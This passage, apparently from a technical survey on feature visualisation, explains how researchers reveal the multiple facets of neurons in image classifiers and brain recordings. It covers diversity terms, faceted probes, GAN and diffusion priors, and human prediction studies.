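For the cat-and-car unit, Olah and colleagues reject that explanation because the optimised images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) agree in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, noting that the cat's head is coherent as a whole and that the car has chrome and corners. If the unit needed only two bright round spots, adding whiskers would not increase its activation. The diversity term could have supplied some of the detail, but it seems unlikely to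 have produced a whole cat's head by itself.

The network's weights offer evidence that doesn't depend on pictures. A unit in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, where Olah and colleagues expected to find another car detector, the network spreads its car signal over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. So the network separates cars from other things and then mixes them back in. Olah and colleagues see this as superposition, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture. These units show that a mixture can arise without any visual similarity between its parts, though mixed4e 55 is not one of them.

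They contrast such units with one that detects dogs' heads from any angle. Over three layers, the network detects left-facing and right-facing heads in separate pathways, which inhibit each other, and a later unit responds to either. Both kinds of unit are wired as an "or", so the distinction rests on people having a single concept for left-facing and right-facing dogs.

Goh and colleagues suggest in passing that the inhibition may also explain why the optimiser sometimes blends facets and sometimes draws only one. A blend scores poorly if evidence for one facet suppresses the other, but it scores best if the two add up, as in the pepper unit.

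### Measuring what a unit tolerates

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert judged their images by eye. At about the same time, Cadena, Weis and colleagues developed a similar idea in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) and used it to measure how much an image can change while a unit keeps responding strongly.

The motivating example is two kinds of cell in the visual cortex. A simple cell fires for stripes of a certain width and orientation in one position. A complex cell fires for the same stripes at any phase, wherever the light and dark bands fall. Activation maximisation produces one striped patch for either cell, so it doesn't show the only difference between them.

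Their method maximises

L = Σ y(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where y(xᵢ) is the unit's activation for image i, and P(xᵢ) is the probability of that image under PixelCNN++, a model of natural images that serves as the image prior. The distance d(xᵢ, xⱼ) compares the activations of two images in the convolutional layer just before the unit's own. The last term uses only the smallest of these distances, so the optimiser has to keep pushing apart whichever two images are most alike.

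Cadena and colleagues maximise the smallest distance between images rather than the average because, for a cell that tolerates every phase equally, the average is highest when half the images are at one phase and half at the opposite phase, giving only two distinct images. Maximising the smallest distance spaces the phases evenly. The Gram matrix term adds up all pairs, so it may have the same weakness as the average. In the pepper example, two identical red peppers and a green one incur exactly the same penalty as a red pepper, a green pepper and a blend. The optimiser prefers the set with the blend only because the blend produces a higher output.

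The constant λ sets how much activation the optimiser may give up for variety. Cadena and colleagues tried values from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time, and chose the largest that kept the average activation above a threshold. The threshold was 80% of the maximum for a simulated cell and 90% for real networks, where they picked it by looking at the images.

They first tested the method on a simulated complex cell whose response stayed above 80% of its maximum at every phase but was slightly higher at one. Without the diversity term, four of six images ended at that phase, so a small preference hid nearly all of the cell's tolerance to phase. With the term, the six images spread evenly over the full range of phases. A small preference may also explain why Erhan and colleagues' random starts kept converging.

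Cadena and colleagues then studied VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier. For the 256 units of one layer in its third block, the diversity term increased the smallest distance between images by a factor of 2 to 100 while reducing activation by no more than 10%. Units in a copy of the network with random weights tolerated much less variation between images, so training must have produced most of this tolerance.

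Nguyen and colleagues saw no noticeable facets in the first two layers of CaffeNet, but Cadena and colleagues found learned tolerance as early as the second convolutional layer of VGG-19. The networks differ, and few people would call a shifted stripe a facet. Still, the comparison suggests that early layers seemed simpler than they are partly because earlier methods searched only for the highest activation.

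The units they examined fell between two extremes:

- Texture detectors respond to a pattern wherever it lies. One responded to a dark grid on a lighter background of any colour. The position and angle of the lines made no difference, but their spacing did.
- Shape detectors need a form in a particular place but tolerate changes to it. One responded to a circle in the lower half of its field of view, in various sizes and colours.

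Cadena and colleagues measured the first kind of tolerance by synthesising one large texture and checking how strongly random crops from it activated the unit. They measured the second by averaging pairs of the unit's six diverse images, pixel by pixel, and checking whether the averages still activated it. Units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other. ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs and about as accurate, had almost no texture detectors in its early layers. Ordinary activation maximisation would not have revealed this difference between the networks.

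They also criticised the usual practice of maximising a whole channel, because the optimiser then fills the image with overlapping copies of the pattern. For example, one unit responded to a circular pattern at the top right with rays pointing to the bottom left, but the image for its whole channel looked like a field of slanted edges.

### What counts as different

The images also depend on which layer the method uses to measure distance. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that were as far as possible from a reference image in one layer but still produced the same response from a unit in a later layer. Their search does not need gradients because it evolves new images from the best ones so far, using a generator trained on natural images.

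For the class outputs of ResNet-50, measuring distance in pixels mostly produced images that differed in brightness and contrast. Measuring it in a middle layer produced differences in texture, and in a late layer, differences in pose. The output tolerates all of these changes, so the number and kind of facets partly reflect the choice of layer. The search was also more permissive than Cadena and colleagues' search. In a test on 77 outputs of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, the images' activation was on average 34% below the reference.

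*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) applied a method developed from that of Cadena and colleagues to living neurons. Ding and colleagues showed mice 5,100 photographs, trained a network to predict how each neuron responded, and used the network to synthesise 20 varied images for each neuron. The next day, they showed these images to the same mice. The network had predicted that the images would produce at least 85% of the response to the neuron's single best image. The measured average across the 500 neurons tested was 75%. Here, however, the images were similar whether Ding and colleagues measured variety by pixels or by the activity of the neuron population.

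Ding and colleagues also tested whether the differences between the varied images were trivial. They altered the best image in random directions, keeping it closer to the original than any of the varied images were, and the response was only 55% of the response to the varied images. So the varied images differ in particular ways that the neuron tolerates. They then searched 41 million crops of natural photographs. The model predicted that only 0.006% would activate a given neuron as strongly as the varied images, and those crops looked like the synthesised images but were less diverse. At least for these neurons, even a large collection of photographs would show less of the variety than the optimiser did.

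### Choosing the facet in advance

Goh and colleagues faced a harder version of the problem in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images from the internet with their captions. Units in the last convolutional layer of its vision side respond to a subject in many forms. For example, one unit responds to spiders, Spider-Man and pictures of the word "spider". OpenAI describes such units as extreme examples of multifaceted neurons. A diversity term might produce a spider, a Spider-Man mask and some lettering, or just three Spider-Man masks in different styles.

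Faceted feature visualisation lets the researcher choose which facet of a feature to visualise. The researcher collects images on a theme, such as faces, and trains a linear probe to distinguish them from generic photographs. The probe computes a weighted sum of a lower layer's activations. Its weights form a vector w, with positive weights for activations that indicate a face and negative weights for those that indicate something else.

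Now split the network in two. Let g(x) be the lower-layer activations for the image x, and let f be everything from there up to the unit, so that ordinary activation maximisation maximises f(g(x)). The faceted method maximises

f(g(x)) + wᵀ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) )

The gradient ∇f(g(x)) is with respect to the lower-layer activations, not the pixels, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so the product in the brackets is a simple attribution score for each lower-layer activation. The probe weights these scores instead of the activations themselves.

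To see why this helps, suppose the lower layer has three activations, for a smile, hair and the written word "joy". A happiness unit computes 2 × smile + 2 × joy, so hair has no effect on it. The face probe has weights of 1 for the smile, 1 for hair and −1 for the word.

Without the gradient factor, the objective would be f(g(x)) + wᵀg(x), which comes to 3 × smile + hair + joy. The optimiser would still gain by writing "joy", and it would also gain by adding hair, which has no effect on the unit. With the factor, the gradient is (2, 0, 2), the second term is 2 × smile − 2 × joy, and the whole objective becomes 4 × smile. Only the smile is left, since it is the one thing that both belongs to a face and drives the unit. (When f is a plain weighted sum, the method simply multiplies each contribution by one plus its probe weight. In a real network, the gradient changes as the image changes.)

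Goh and colleagues tried leaving out the factor and found the images far worse. They believe that the gradient filters g(x) by reducing the parts that do not matter to the unit. They also replaced the raw activations in the diversity term with the same product, and report that this dramatically improved the images. If they are right about the filtering, some of the artefacts in the earlier images may have come from measuring differences that the unit ignores. They give no measurements for either comparison.

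Goh and colleagues took photographs for the architecture, indoor and nature themes from SUN397, a dataset of scenes. They used the marked regions of people and objects in VOC2012 for poses, and a mixture of two portrait collections, FairFace and Flickr-Faces-HQ, for faces. OpenAI's summary also shows a text facet, a logo facet and an unrestricted image for each unit.

The face facet worked well on a group of units that respond to emotions. It showed a smile for one unit, crying for another and wide-eyed shock for a third. These units also respond to many other things, including words like "joy" for the happiness unit, and "OMG!" and even mostly hidden faces for the surprise unit. An unrestricted image has to combine all of these, whereas the face facet gives a picture that a person can recognise at once.

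A clean picture of a face is weak evidence that faces matter much to the unit, because the researcher asked for a face. In principle the gradient factor guards against this, since the second term would add nothing if the unit made no use of the activations that indicate faces. But even slight use might be enough to produce a clean face, and the picture alone would not show how slight it was. The probe may also learn incidental features of its training images, such as the framing of a portrait. It would help to report how strongly each faceted image activates the unit compared with the unrestricted one.

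*NeuroInspect* (2023), a method for finding the causes of a classifier's mistakes, uses words instead of a collection of themed images. It optimises an image to increase the weighted sum of a unit's activation and a class output, multiplied by the CLIP similarity between the image and a text prompt for the class. This is more convenient because it works for any class with a name. But CLIP also helps to shape the image, so a recognisable flower may come as much from CLIP as from the unit under study.

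The diversity term and the faceted method therefore suit different stages of an investigation. The diversity term revealed cars in mixed4e 55, where nobody studying the unit would have thought to ask for them. It also produces spurious differences, which the researcher has to separate from the real ones. The faceted method gives cleaner pictures and makes it easy to compare many units on one theme, but it misses any facet outside the list of themes. If the themes were only faces, text and buildings, a unit for cats and cars might look like a vague cat unit.

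### Units that join facets by spelling

CLIP also has units that fit neither of the earlier categories. In a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer, Goh and colleagues judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic with interpretable facets, and could not yet interpret the other 6%. Many of the polysemantic units respond to a mix of things that seems more than coincidental. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors.

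The connection seems to be in the spelling. Goh and colleagues call such units conjoined, because their concepts overlap superficially in one facet, here the written word, and diverge in the others. A text facet of the Philadelphia unit would suggest a single feature, the letters "Phil", while pictures of the city and of the islands would suggest unrelated concepts. The result of the test that Olah and colleagues applied to cats and cars, whether the parts share a feature, would therefore depend on the facet.

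Goh and colleagues offer three possible reasons for such units. The units may be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet tell the words apart. Some cases, such as very large lettering, may still be hard to distinguish. Or joining related words may be an efficient way to pack concepts into a limited number of units. Goh and colleagues have not ruled out coincidence, since with so many units and facets some will overlap by chance.

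### The Africa unit

All the methods so far look for images that activate a unit strongly. Goh and colleagues also examined lower activations. They divided a unit's range of activations into equal steps, from the most negative to the most positive, and collected images for each step. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each one had activated the unit.

One of the units Goh and colleagues studied this way responds to Africa, and they labelled more than 400 images for it. (They call it the East Africa unit, although the country name that activates it most is Ghana, in West Africa.) The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, while medium activations came mostly from images related to ethnicity. The two groups overlap somewhat, since they also list people of African descent among the strongest triggers. But it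 was the first unit they had studied closely in which medium activations seemed to mean something different from strong ones.

They suggest that this reflects how informative each clue is. Flags are rare in photographs but identify a country almost with certainty. A person's appearance is only weak evidence of where a photograph comes from, but it is present in every picture of people. Medium activations are also far more common than strong ones, so in practice this unit may respond to ethnicity much more often than to flags. Someone who saw only the images that activate it most strongly would call it a detector of national symbols and could miss a possible source of racial bias.

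Not every unit changes its meaning in this way. More than 90% of the images that most strongly activated a Donald Trump unit, at over 30 standard deviations, were related to Trump. Close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it more weakly, so the top images are a reasonable guide to the rest.

The problem of the Africa unit remains whether one asks for variety or chooses a theme. Cadena and colleagues kept only images that averaged at least 90% of the maximum activation, and Ding and colleagues set their limit at 85%, so both would exclude a facet that never excites the unit more than moderately. Tausani and colleagues' search holds a unit near the activation level that a reference image produces. That level could in principle be moderate, but in their experiments the reference was the unit's most exciting image.

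## Drawing facets with a generative image model: from GANs to diffusion

Most of the images described so far came from a search over pixels, with only a simple regulariser to keep the result natural. A generative model, a network trained to produce images like real photographs, is a much stronger prior. Because it encodes what photographs usually contain, it can add details that don't affect the unit's activation.

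### Searching a generator's codes

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator, G, that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained G to reconstruct a photograph from the activations it produces in CaffeNet's fc6 layer. Training pushed the reconstruction to match the original in its pixels and in the activations it causes. G was also trained to fool a discriminator, a second network that learns at the same time to distinguish reconstructions from real images. Two networks trained against each other like this form a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

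Activation maximisation then looks for the best code instead of the best image:

z* = argmax [ a(G(z)) − λ‖z‖ ]

Here a is the unit's activation, ‖z‖ is the length of the code z, and λ is a small constant (0.005). The gradient passes from the unit back to the image, then through G to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues also clipped each number in the code to a range typical of real photographs.

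The results look natural because the search can only reach images that G can produce, and those contain hardly any static. Each number in an fc6 code influences the whole picture instead of a single pixel, which also prevents the scattered fragments that simple regularisers leave. When Nguyen and colleagues tried generators whose codes came from convolutional layers, the fragments returned. They suggest that each number in such a code controls only a small area, so nothing in the search determines whether the image shows one robin or four.

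The generator was trained on ImageNet, but it also produced convincing scenes for an AlexNet trained to recognise types of places. It worked less well for GoogLeNet and ResNet, whose architectures differ more from CaffeNet's. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable the image was.

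A generator alone does little to reveal facets, because optimisation from different random starting points tended to produce much the same composition. For "cardoon", a plant like a large thistle, the result was a close-up of the plant against a green background, which closely resembled the nine training photographs that activated the output most.

### Adding a second unit

Nguyen and colleagues came across one way to get a different facet while trying to make art. They searched for a code that activates two units at once. Simply adding the two activations often failed, because whichever unit was easier to activate took over, and a search for "bell pepper" and "candle" might produce only a pepper. They therefore added a penalty on the difference between the activations a₁ and a₂:

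z* = argmax [ a₁(G(z)) + a₂(G(z)) − λ‖z‖ − γ |a₁(G(z)) − a₂(G(z))| ]

Suppose γ is 1 and the code is short enough to ignore. A picture with a pepper activation of 10 and a candle activation of 2 scores 12 − 8 = 4. A balanced picture, with 5 for each, scores higher, at 10.

Combining "American lobster" with "candle" produced images of people eating a lobster from a plate, and combining "prison" with "candle" produced images of the outside of a prison at night. Nguyen and colleagues describe these as new facets of the units. Other pairs only mixed two objects. For example, "goldfish" and "brambling", a kind of finch, produced a red brambling.

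Like the face probe in Goh and colleagues' faceted method, the second unit steers the search towards one theme, but it also adds its own content to the picture. The dinner table may be there mainly because people put candles on tables, and the penalty allows the lobster output to respond much more weakly than it could. To count as a facet of "lobster", the dinner scene should activate the lobster output strongly on its own, and more strongly than the same scene without a lobster.

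### Plug and Play Generative Networks

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, looked for variety more systematically. Instead of searching for the single best image, they draw samples from all the images that suit a class. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x given a class is proportional to p(x), how likely the image is in general, times p(class | x), the probability that the classifier assigns to the class. Each step of their sampler is

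new x = x + ε₁ × (gradient of log p(x)) + ε₂ × (gradient of log p(class | x)) + noise

The ε₁ term is the prior, which moves the image towards images that are common in general. The ε₂ term raises the classifier's confidence in the class. The noise shifts every value by a random amount of typical size ε₃. Setting ε₁ and ε₃ to zero gives activation maximisation without a prior.

In theory, the noise produces variety. Without it, the sampler would climb to a nearby peak and stop. A suitable amount of noise keeps moving the sampler off the peaks, so that over a long run it spends time in each region in proportion to the total probability there. Suppose one facet has a relative probability density of 2 over a region of width 1, and another has a density of 1 over a region of width 6. A perfect optimiser would only ever show the first facet, because its density is higher. A sampler would spend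 2/8 of its time on the first facet and 6/8 on the second.

Nobody can compute p(x) for photographs, but the rule needs only its gradient. A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from its input, supplies an approximation, because the difference between its output and its input points towards more likely images. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the rule to pixels, the images grew blurry and changed only slightly over hundreds of steps. They then applied it to the generator's codes:

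new z = z + ε₁ × (R(z) − z) + ε₂ × (gradient of log p(class | G(z))) + noise

In the best version, R(z) is the fc6 code that AlexNet produces from the image G(z). The prior term therefore moves z towards a code that stays roughly the same when G turns it into an image and AlexNet encodes that image.

The settings of this version do not fit the theory well. Nguyen and colleagues set the weight of the prior term (ε₁) to 10⁻⁵, the class term (ε₂) to 1 and the noise (ε₃) to 10⁻¹⁷. The average fc6 activation is about 10, so such noise can hardly move the code. More noise often made the images worse without reliably making the sampler move faster. In practice, the variety came mostly from the learned prior. With ε₁ at zero, a sampler for "planetarium" kept producing the same building. With a small value it moved from one planetarium to another, and with a large one it drifted to images unrelated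 to the class. Perhaps the prior pulls the code off a peak and the class term then moves it back up by another route.

To visualise a hidden unit, the method uses the unit in place of the class. Nguyen and colleagues ran ten samplers of 200 steps each for a face-detecting channel of AlexNet. From the 2,000 images, they kept those in which the channel had a softmax probability of at least 0.97 among the channels at the same position, and arranged 400 of them with t-SNE. The images showed human faces from several angles, dogs' faces and masks, but also houses whose windows look like eye sockets, and a green patch above a flesh-coloured one, like hair above a face. The method found the houses without anyone choosing themes or rewarding differences between images. The filter ensures that the network itself responds to every image shown.

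The samples still varied less than real photographs. The average similarity between two images of the same class was 0.23 for the samples and 0.10 for ImageNet. The unit may therefore have facets that the samples don't show.

### What the generator can add

In their paper on the original generator method, Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in a synthesised image for "lawn mower" gives us more confidence that the output responds to grass. This is reasonable with a weak prior, as it was for the table under the milk can. But a generator trained on ImageNet contains information about tables and lawns, so the grass may come from the generator.

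Suppose a generator has a single dial that goes from 0 to 4, and it always draws a mower and grass together, each at a strength equal to the dial setting. Unit A computes 2 × mower, and unit B computes mower + grass. Both outputs equal twice the dial setting, so searching for the image that maximises either unit ends at 4, with an output of 8. The two searches produce identical pictures, although grass has no effect on unit A.

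To test how much the generator determines the picture, Nguyen and colleagues kept it fixed and changed the network being visualised. They trained three new networks, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. For the first network they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. The same generator produced coherent objects for the ordinary classes and cut-up, miscoloured or washed-out ones for the altered classes.

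This is good evidence that the overall structure, colour and sharpness of the pictures depend on the network. Two smaller experiments support this. When Nguyen and colleagues visualised one network at successive stages of training, the picture for "swimming trunks" changed from people in a blue sea to the garment itself, although the generator stayed the same. To find out why some pictures lacked a complete object, showing only patches of a dog's fur for example, they split five such classes into standard views and all other photographs, and retrained the network. The pictures for the standard-view classes then showed standard views, such as a whole school bus, although such views had made up only 2% of the original school bus photographs.

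None of these experiments shows whether the grass under a mower comes from the generator or from the network being visualised. The shuffled quarters and swapped colours affected the whole image, and a background is a subtler detail. More importantly, the generator and the networks were all trained on ImageNet, so they learned from the same objects against the same backgrounds.

A generator can also leave things out. Nguyen and colleagues found that theirs drew human and animal faces poorly for some hidden units. In the Plug and Play experiments, pictures made from captions often failed for "people" and "giraffe", which are not ImageNet categories. A generator may replace something unusual with something familiar, whereas optimising pixels directly can at least produce a crude version of it.

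### DiG-IN: optimising a diffusion model

Newer methods use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image remains. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, also takes a text description that guides every step. It was trained on a much larger and more varied set of images than ImageNet, so it can draw more kinds of facet, but more of its learned knowledge might also end up in the picture.

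Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, treat the entire image generation process as a single function. They use a deterministic version of Stable Diffusion, in which the same starting noise and text always give the same image, so they can follow the gradient of a unit's activation back through all the steps. The search adjusts the starting noise and the numerical encoding of the text, which no longer has to correspond to actual words.

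The search needs a good starting point, which DiG-IN finds using the training photographs that most activate the unit. A model that describes images lists the objects in these photographs, and Stable Diffusion draws each one. The search begins from the object whose drawings produce the highest average activation. This favours a single facet, but starting a separate search from every object on the list would be an easy way to look for others.

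The main example distinguishes between different units, not facets of a single unit. Four units in the last hidden layer of an ImageNet classifier all respond to some kind of water. The optimised images showed four different kinds, and each image strongly activated the unit it was optimised for but not the other three. Stable Diffusion was the same in all four searches, so it cannot explain the differences by itself.

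Augustin and colleagues also start from a real photograph and change only part of it. For a unit associated with the class "fiddler crab", they raised or lowered the activation while penalising changes to the crab. Raising it added sand to the background and lowering it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly, though the crab stayed almost the same. In another test, they raised a component that earlier work had found with a form of PCA and linked to great white sharks. In photographs of a fireboat and an alligator, this changed the surface of the water, and the classifier then labelled both "great white shark", though neither picture contained any part of a shark.

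Pairs of images like these reduce the problem of the prior, because most of the picture comes from the photograph and is the same in both versions. But a diffusion model that adds sand may also add the light of a beach, and either could drive the unit. Here too, the more realistic images activated the units less strongly than those from an older method, which changes pixels without a generative model and added patterns that looked artificial.

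### DEXTER: optimising the words

DiG-IN optimises a text encoding, which is a list of numbers that people cannot read. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words, so it produces a readable prompt as well as a picture.

1. Start from a template with some fixed text and several blanks.
2. Let BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, complete the blanks. A set of adjustable vectors placed in front of the template influences which words it picks. These vectors, called a soft prompt, are the only part that the method trains.
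3. Give the completed prompt to Stable Diffusion, which draws an image.
4. Run the image through the classifier and compute the activation loss. For a hidden unit with activation n, the loss is −n. For a class with probability n, it is −log n.
5. Follow the gradient back through the classifier, Stable Diffusion and BERT, and adjust the soft prompt to lower the loss.

Picking a word is normally a discrete choice, which would block the gradient, so the method uses an approximation that lets it through. The gradient that reached the soft prompt was still too weak, so Carnemolla and colleagues track the word with the best average loss for each blank and reward BERT for predicting it again. With several blanks, this reward raised the average number of images that activated the intended class from 12 to 75 out of 100.

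They compared these prompts with three alternatives on 30 ImageNet classes. Earlier work had labelled the features the classifier relies on as spurious (such as a typical background) for half of the classes and as core (part of the object) for the other half. The table gives the average number of images out of 100 that activated the class.

| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features |
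|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer, an earlier diffusion method | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

The class-name prompt controls for the prior, because it contains no information from the classifier. For classes with core features, DEXTER improves on it by only one or two images in a hundred, so prompting Stable Diffusion with the class name was already enough. The optimised words help mainly where the classifier depends on something other than the object, and there they gain about 20 images in a hundred. The size of this gain is uncertain, because there were only 15 classes of each kind and results varied widely between them (the standard deviations in that column are between 31 and 41).

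DEXTER's pictures for "dog sled" suggest why a name can be insufficient. None of the pictures for the class's five most active hidden features contained a sled. In a separate comparison, 100 participants compared pictures from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with heat maps of the regions the classifier relied on. They more often saw a match in meaning or context for DEXTER, and a match in shape, texture or colour for DiffExplainer. This is to be expected, since DEXTER can specify its pictures only in words.

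Carnemolla and colleagues also checked whether the starting words bias the result. They began the search for "tiger" with the word "lion", for example, and report that DEXTER consistently recovered features of the right class. In another test, they took the reports that a language model writes from DEXTER's pictures and added the most prominent visual cue from each to the image prompt. This raised the classifier's activation, so the cues were relevant to the classifier and not invented by the language model.

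DEXTER is less suited to finding facets. All the images from one prompt are generated from the same words, and a facet that can't be described briefly, like the vaguely goggle-shaped outline that may activate the "something underwater" unit, might never appear.

### Groups of dimensions in the visual cortex

The same tools can show what a population of living neurons encodes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex*, apply a method called MIG-Vis to recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. The recordings cover 58 channels in one animal and 110 in the other. The monkeys had viewed 5,760 grey images of objects in eight categories.

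Single neurons there respond to a mixture of properties, such as an object's category and its rotation, so Wang and colleagues first look for axes that separate these properties better. They train a neural network to compress each response into 24 numbers, in four groups of six, using training that encourages the groups to be statistically independent. These 24 numbers account for 77% of the variance in one monkey's recordings and 82% in the other's.

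To show what a group encodes, the method partly covers one of the images with noise and has a diffusion model remove the noise. Meanwhile, it shifts the group's six numbers up or down and guides the diffusion model towards an image that has high mutual information with the shifted numbers. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Shifting the first group rotated the object, while shifting the second changed its category and could turn a face into a strawberry. The third group altered the appearance of faces and strawberries but had little effect on cars, while the fourth altered cars and tables but hardly affected faces. Shifting the same two numbers within the third group changed the direction of gaze in faces but the surface texture in strawberries.

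Wang and colleagues used rotation angles and category labels to train the rotation and category groups, which makes the results for those two groups less surprising. The third and fourth groups had no labels, so they are better evidence of structure in the recordings. But the interpretation is based on looking at edits of a few starting images. Unlike Ding and colleagues' mice, the monkeys did not see the new images, so it is hard to tell which changes the neurons would respond to and which the diffusion model added to keep the object plausible.

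### Methods without a generator

One response to these problems is to use a prior that contains no objects. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called MACO. Any image can be written as a sum of waves with different frequencies and directions. Each wave's magnitude is its strength, and its phase sets the position of its crests. People recognise objects mainly from the phases, so MACO fixes the magnitudes at their ImageNet averages and lets the optimiser change only the phases.

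Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had also optimised waves instead of pixels, but without fixing the magnitudes. Fel and colleagues found that for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, this Fourier method put far more energy into fine detail than natural images contain. MACO prevents this by fixing the magnitudes at their average for natural images. These averages contain no information about tables or grass, so if MACO's picture of a milk can included a recognisable table, the table would probably have come from the network.

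MACO produces one image per target, but the target can be a direction in activation space. Fel and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation to split the activations for a class into several directions, much as Wei and colleagues had done for their "styles", and then produced an image for each. This gives several images per class without a generator.

MACO's images are more abstract than those from diffusion models, but in an experiment with 174 participants, they helped people predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a class output more. Images from the older Fourier method did not help significantly.

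Experiments with MACO also show a trade-off between activating a unit as strongly as possible and producing a natural-looking image that resembles what the unit normally responds to. The full method averages each step over random crops of the image with added noise. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and noise, the class output rose from about 5 to 12, but the images moved further from real photographs of the class.

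*VITAL* adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of real reference images, rather than maximising an activation. For each channel, it sorts the activations of the new image and the reference and compares them rank by rank. If a channel of the new image has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions, and the reference has 2, 4 and 9, then the targets for those positions are 9, 2 and 4. The loss is the average squared difference, here (16 + 1 + 1)/3 = 6. Sorting discards the positions, so the new image can have a different layout from the reference. Repeated patterns raise the loss because they give a channel more high activations than real images do.

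For a class output, the references are random training photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the image patches that activate it most, and the method weights each activation by an attribution score that measures its relevance to the unit. Without these weights, the picture for a unit that detects animals' ears might include grass, because ears and grass often occur together.

The *VITAL* paper tests how realistic generated images are by comparing them with photographs of five dog breeds on a t-SNE map of activations from the last hidden layer of ResNet-50. The photographs formed five separate clusters. The Fourier-based images collapsed to a single point far from all of them. Images from DeepInversion, another method that uses statistics of a network's activations, fell in the right clusters, but it was hard to recognise a dog in them. VITAL's images fell near the cluster centres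 and showed recognisable breeds.

The collapse is striking, but distances on a t-SNE map are unreliable, and the five images cannot have had identical activations if they raised five different outputs. Other results in the paper support the collapse, since ResNet-50 assigned only 21% of the older Fourier images and 29% of MACO's to the class whose output they were meant to raise. These rates may be low partly because the optimiser raised the pre-softmax output, as with the grocery store and the fig. Fel and colleagues reported that other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of MACO's images for a related network, but they used larger images and different settings.

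VITAL's success on the same test is less informative, because the method explicitly matches the activations of photographs of the class, so its images should land among them. In the basic version for class outputs, the loss does not use the output, and neither does the clustering in multifaceted feature visualisation. CLIP recognised 67% of VITAL's ResNet-50 images, almost as many as of real photographs (69%) and far more than of MACO's (13%). The 58 participants in a study also rated VITAL's images much higher. These results show that the images are readable, but an image could do well on both tests while showing things that do not affect the output.

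VITAL uses reference images in place of a generative model, but this brings back the problem of mixed facets, because it averages the sorted activations when there are several references. If a redness channel has an activation of 4 everywhere in photographs of red peppers and 0 everywhere in photographs of green ones, the target is 2 everywhere, which matches neither. Drawing one facet would require references from that facet alone, for example from one cluster.

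### Testing a detail

A strong prior can therefore produce a clear picture with some details that are irrelevant to the unit, while a weak prior can leave a relevant picture unreadable. Adjusting the prior's strength slightly does not solve this, because the picture alone does not show which details the unit responds to, whereas measuring each detail's effect on the unit does.

Erasing the grass distinguishes the two made-up units that gave the same picture of a mower on grass. Unit A's output stays at 8, while unit B's falls from 8 to 4. The same test works with a real unit. One covers or replaces the doubtful detail, leaves every other pixel unchanged, and measures the activation again. Covering part of an image may lower the activation simply by making the image less natural, so the fall should be larger than when one covers an equal area elsewhere. The generator should not redraw the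 rest of the picture, since it might change other things that go with grass.

Another useful check is to change the target while keeping the prior. If the same generator, started from the same code, puts grass under mowers, dogs and footballs, the grass is weak evidence about the mower output. The prior can also be changed while the target stays the same. If a table appears in both a diffusion model's picture and MACO's, it cannot come from the diffusion model alone.

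For the face-detecting channel, one could start with real photographs of houses that activate it, cover the windows in one copy and an equal area of wall in another, and compare the two activations. If covering the windows reduced the activation much more, that would confirm that the channel responds to them, leaving only the question of whether to call them faces.

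## Can people predict a network from its visualisations?

If a visualisation shows what a unit responds to, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. For years, researchers mostly judged visualisations by how they looked. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports what was probably the first test of whether people can make such predictions for hidden units.

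### Choosing between two photographs

Each trial used one channel of InceptionV1. One side of the screen showed nine reference images that activated the channel strongly, and the other showed nine that activated it least. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and participants had to pick the one that activated it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were either synthetic, made with Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's method, or dataset examples, which Borowski and colleagues had intended only as a simple baseline.

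The first experiment had ten participants, all of whom knew convolutional networks. The second had 23, including 13 laypeople. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the task online with 260 people, split equally between the two kinds of reference image (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021). The table gives the share of correct answers.

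| Experiment | Synthetic images | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 10 experts | 82% | 92% |
| Laboratory, 23 people | 72% | 91% |
| The same 23 people, with a single strong image | 65% | 73% |
| Online, 260 people | 65% | 84% |

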